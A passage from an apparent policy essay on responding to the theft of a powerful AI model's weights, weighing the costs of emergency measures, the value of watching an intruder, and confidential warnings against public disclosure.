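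Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the other 990 organisations can do with the model. Many already know of more flaws than they can repair, so they would benefit mainly if the model also wrote and tested patches. The developer could reduce the risk by letting new users scan only their own code, as Anthropic did in August. With hosted access, it could also still close accounts, so a theft is a much better argument for widening that access than for publishing the weights.

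### False alarms, panic and the chance to watch the thief

Warnings cost money, and some will be wrong. Let q be the chance that the theft is real, B the damage that an emergency measure would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when

qB > C, or q > C/B

Suppose disconnecting a hospital's old scanners would cost $50,000 and prevent $1 million of damage if the theft is real. Disconnecting them is worth doing if the chance of a theft is above 5%. Closing a plant for two weeks might cost $5 million and prevent $10 million of damage, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 50%.

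A security team can therefore warn others before it is certain. It can recommend easy measures while the evidence is weak and more demanding ones if the evidence improves, which supports Kwon's conclusion about partial information. But if most early warnings prove false, recipients will start to ignore all of them, including any that are true.

Public alarm, such as the confusion over the FBI's ARTEX alert, is a weaker reason for silence because clear instructions would prevent some of it. For example, officials could say which organisations need outside help now and which only need to install patches.

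If the intruder is still in the developer's network, staying quiet for a while may let investigators learn who the intruder is, which machines the intruder uses and what else is missing, as Clifford Stoll did with his decoy files. The best time to watch is before the intruder finishes copying the weights, provided the developer can keep them from leaving. Watching afterwards may still produce useful evidence, but the thief can already use the model while defenders keep to their old schedules. A few days of silence may be worth that risk, but several months would use up most of a lead that lasts only that long.

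### A public announcement or a confidential warning

A confidential warning to the operators of critical systems and the main software makers avoids some of these drawbacks. It can include details that would help the thief if they were public, such as the commands the stolen model tends to use. It also lets repairs begin before the thief knows the theft has been noticed. In the example of the 800 flaws, a month of confidential work at the emergency pace would leave 600, so a thief who attacked as soon as the theft became public would find a quarter fewer flaws than after an immediate announcement. The faster repairs might alert the thief, but software companies have issued so many patches in 2026 that a further increase may not look unusual.

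But a confidential warning misses many of those at risk. Volunteer maintainers and small clinics are unlikely to be on the list, as are the owners of many exposed industrial control systems, whom officials can't easily identify. Even an organisation on the list may respond slowly if the message goes to the wrong inbox, as happened in Australia, or if its managers can't tell staff why they must work through the weekend.

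A secret shared this widely may also leak. If each of 100 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With 20 recipients, it would be about 18%. Leaks can be slow, however. OpenAI's whole staff knew of the forum intrusion for 15 months before the newspapers did. If the news does leak, small organisations will hear a rumour without instructions on what to do.

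Full disclosure reaches far more people and lets outsiders check whether the developer and the government are doing enough. For example, a foreign ministry overlooked in a confidential warning could start searching its networks for intruders. The main danger is still that the news will prompt the thief to attack early. However, a spy already reading the ministry's documents has less to gain from a sudden attack and more to lose from a search.

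For most thefts, a short confidential stage followed by a public announcement seems better than either alone. The developer could tell the main software makers and critical operators within days, give them specific instructions, and ask them to confirm when they have carried them out. The NHS had no such confirmation step before WannaCry. The announcement could follow two to four weeks later. Somebody should set that date at the start, because the developer, the police and the intelligence agencies will each have reasons to postpone it. If an agency knows of the theft only through a spy whose life is at risk, the announcement may have to wait longer, but software makers can still issue urgent patches without explaining why.
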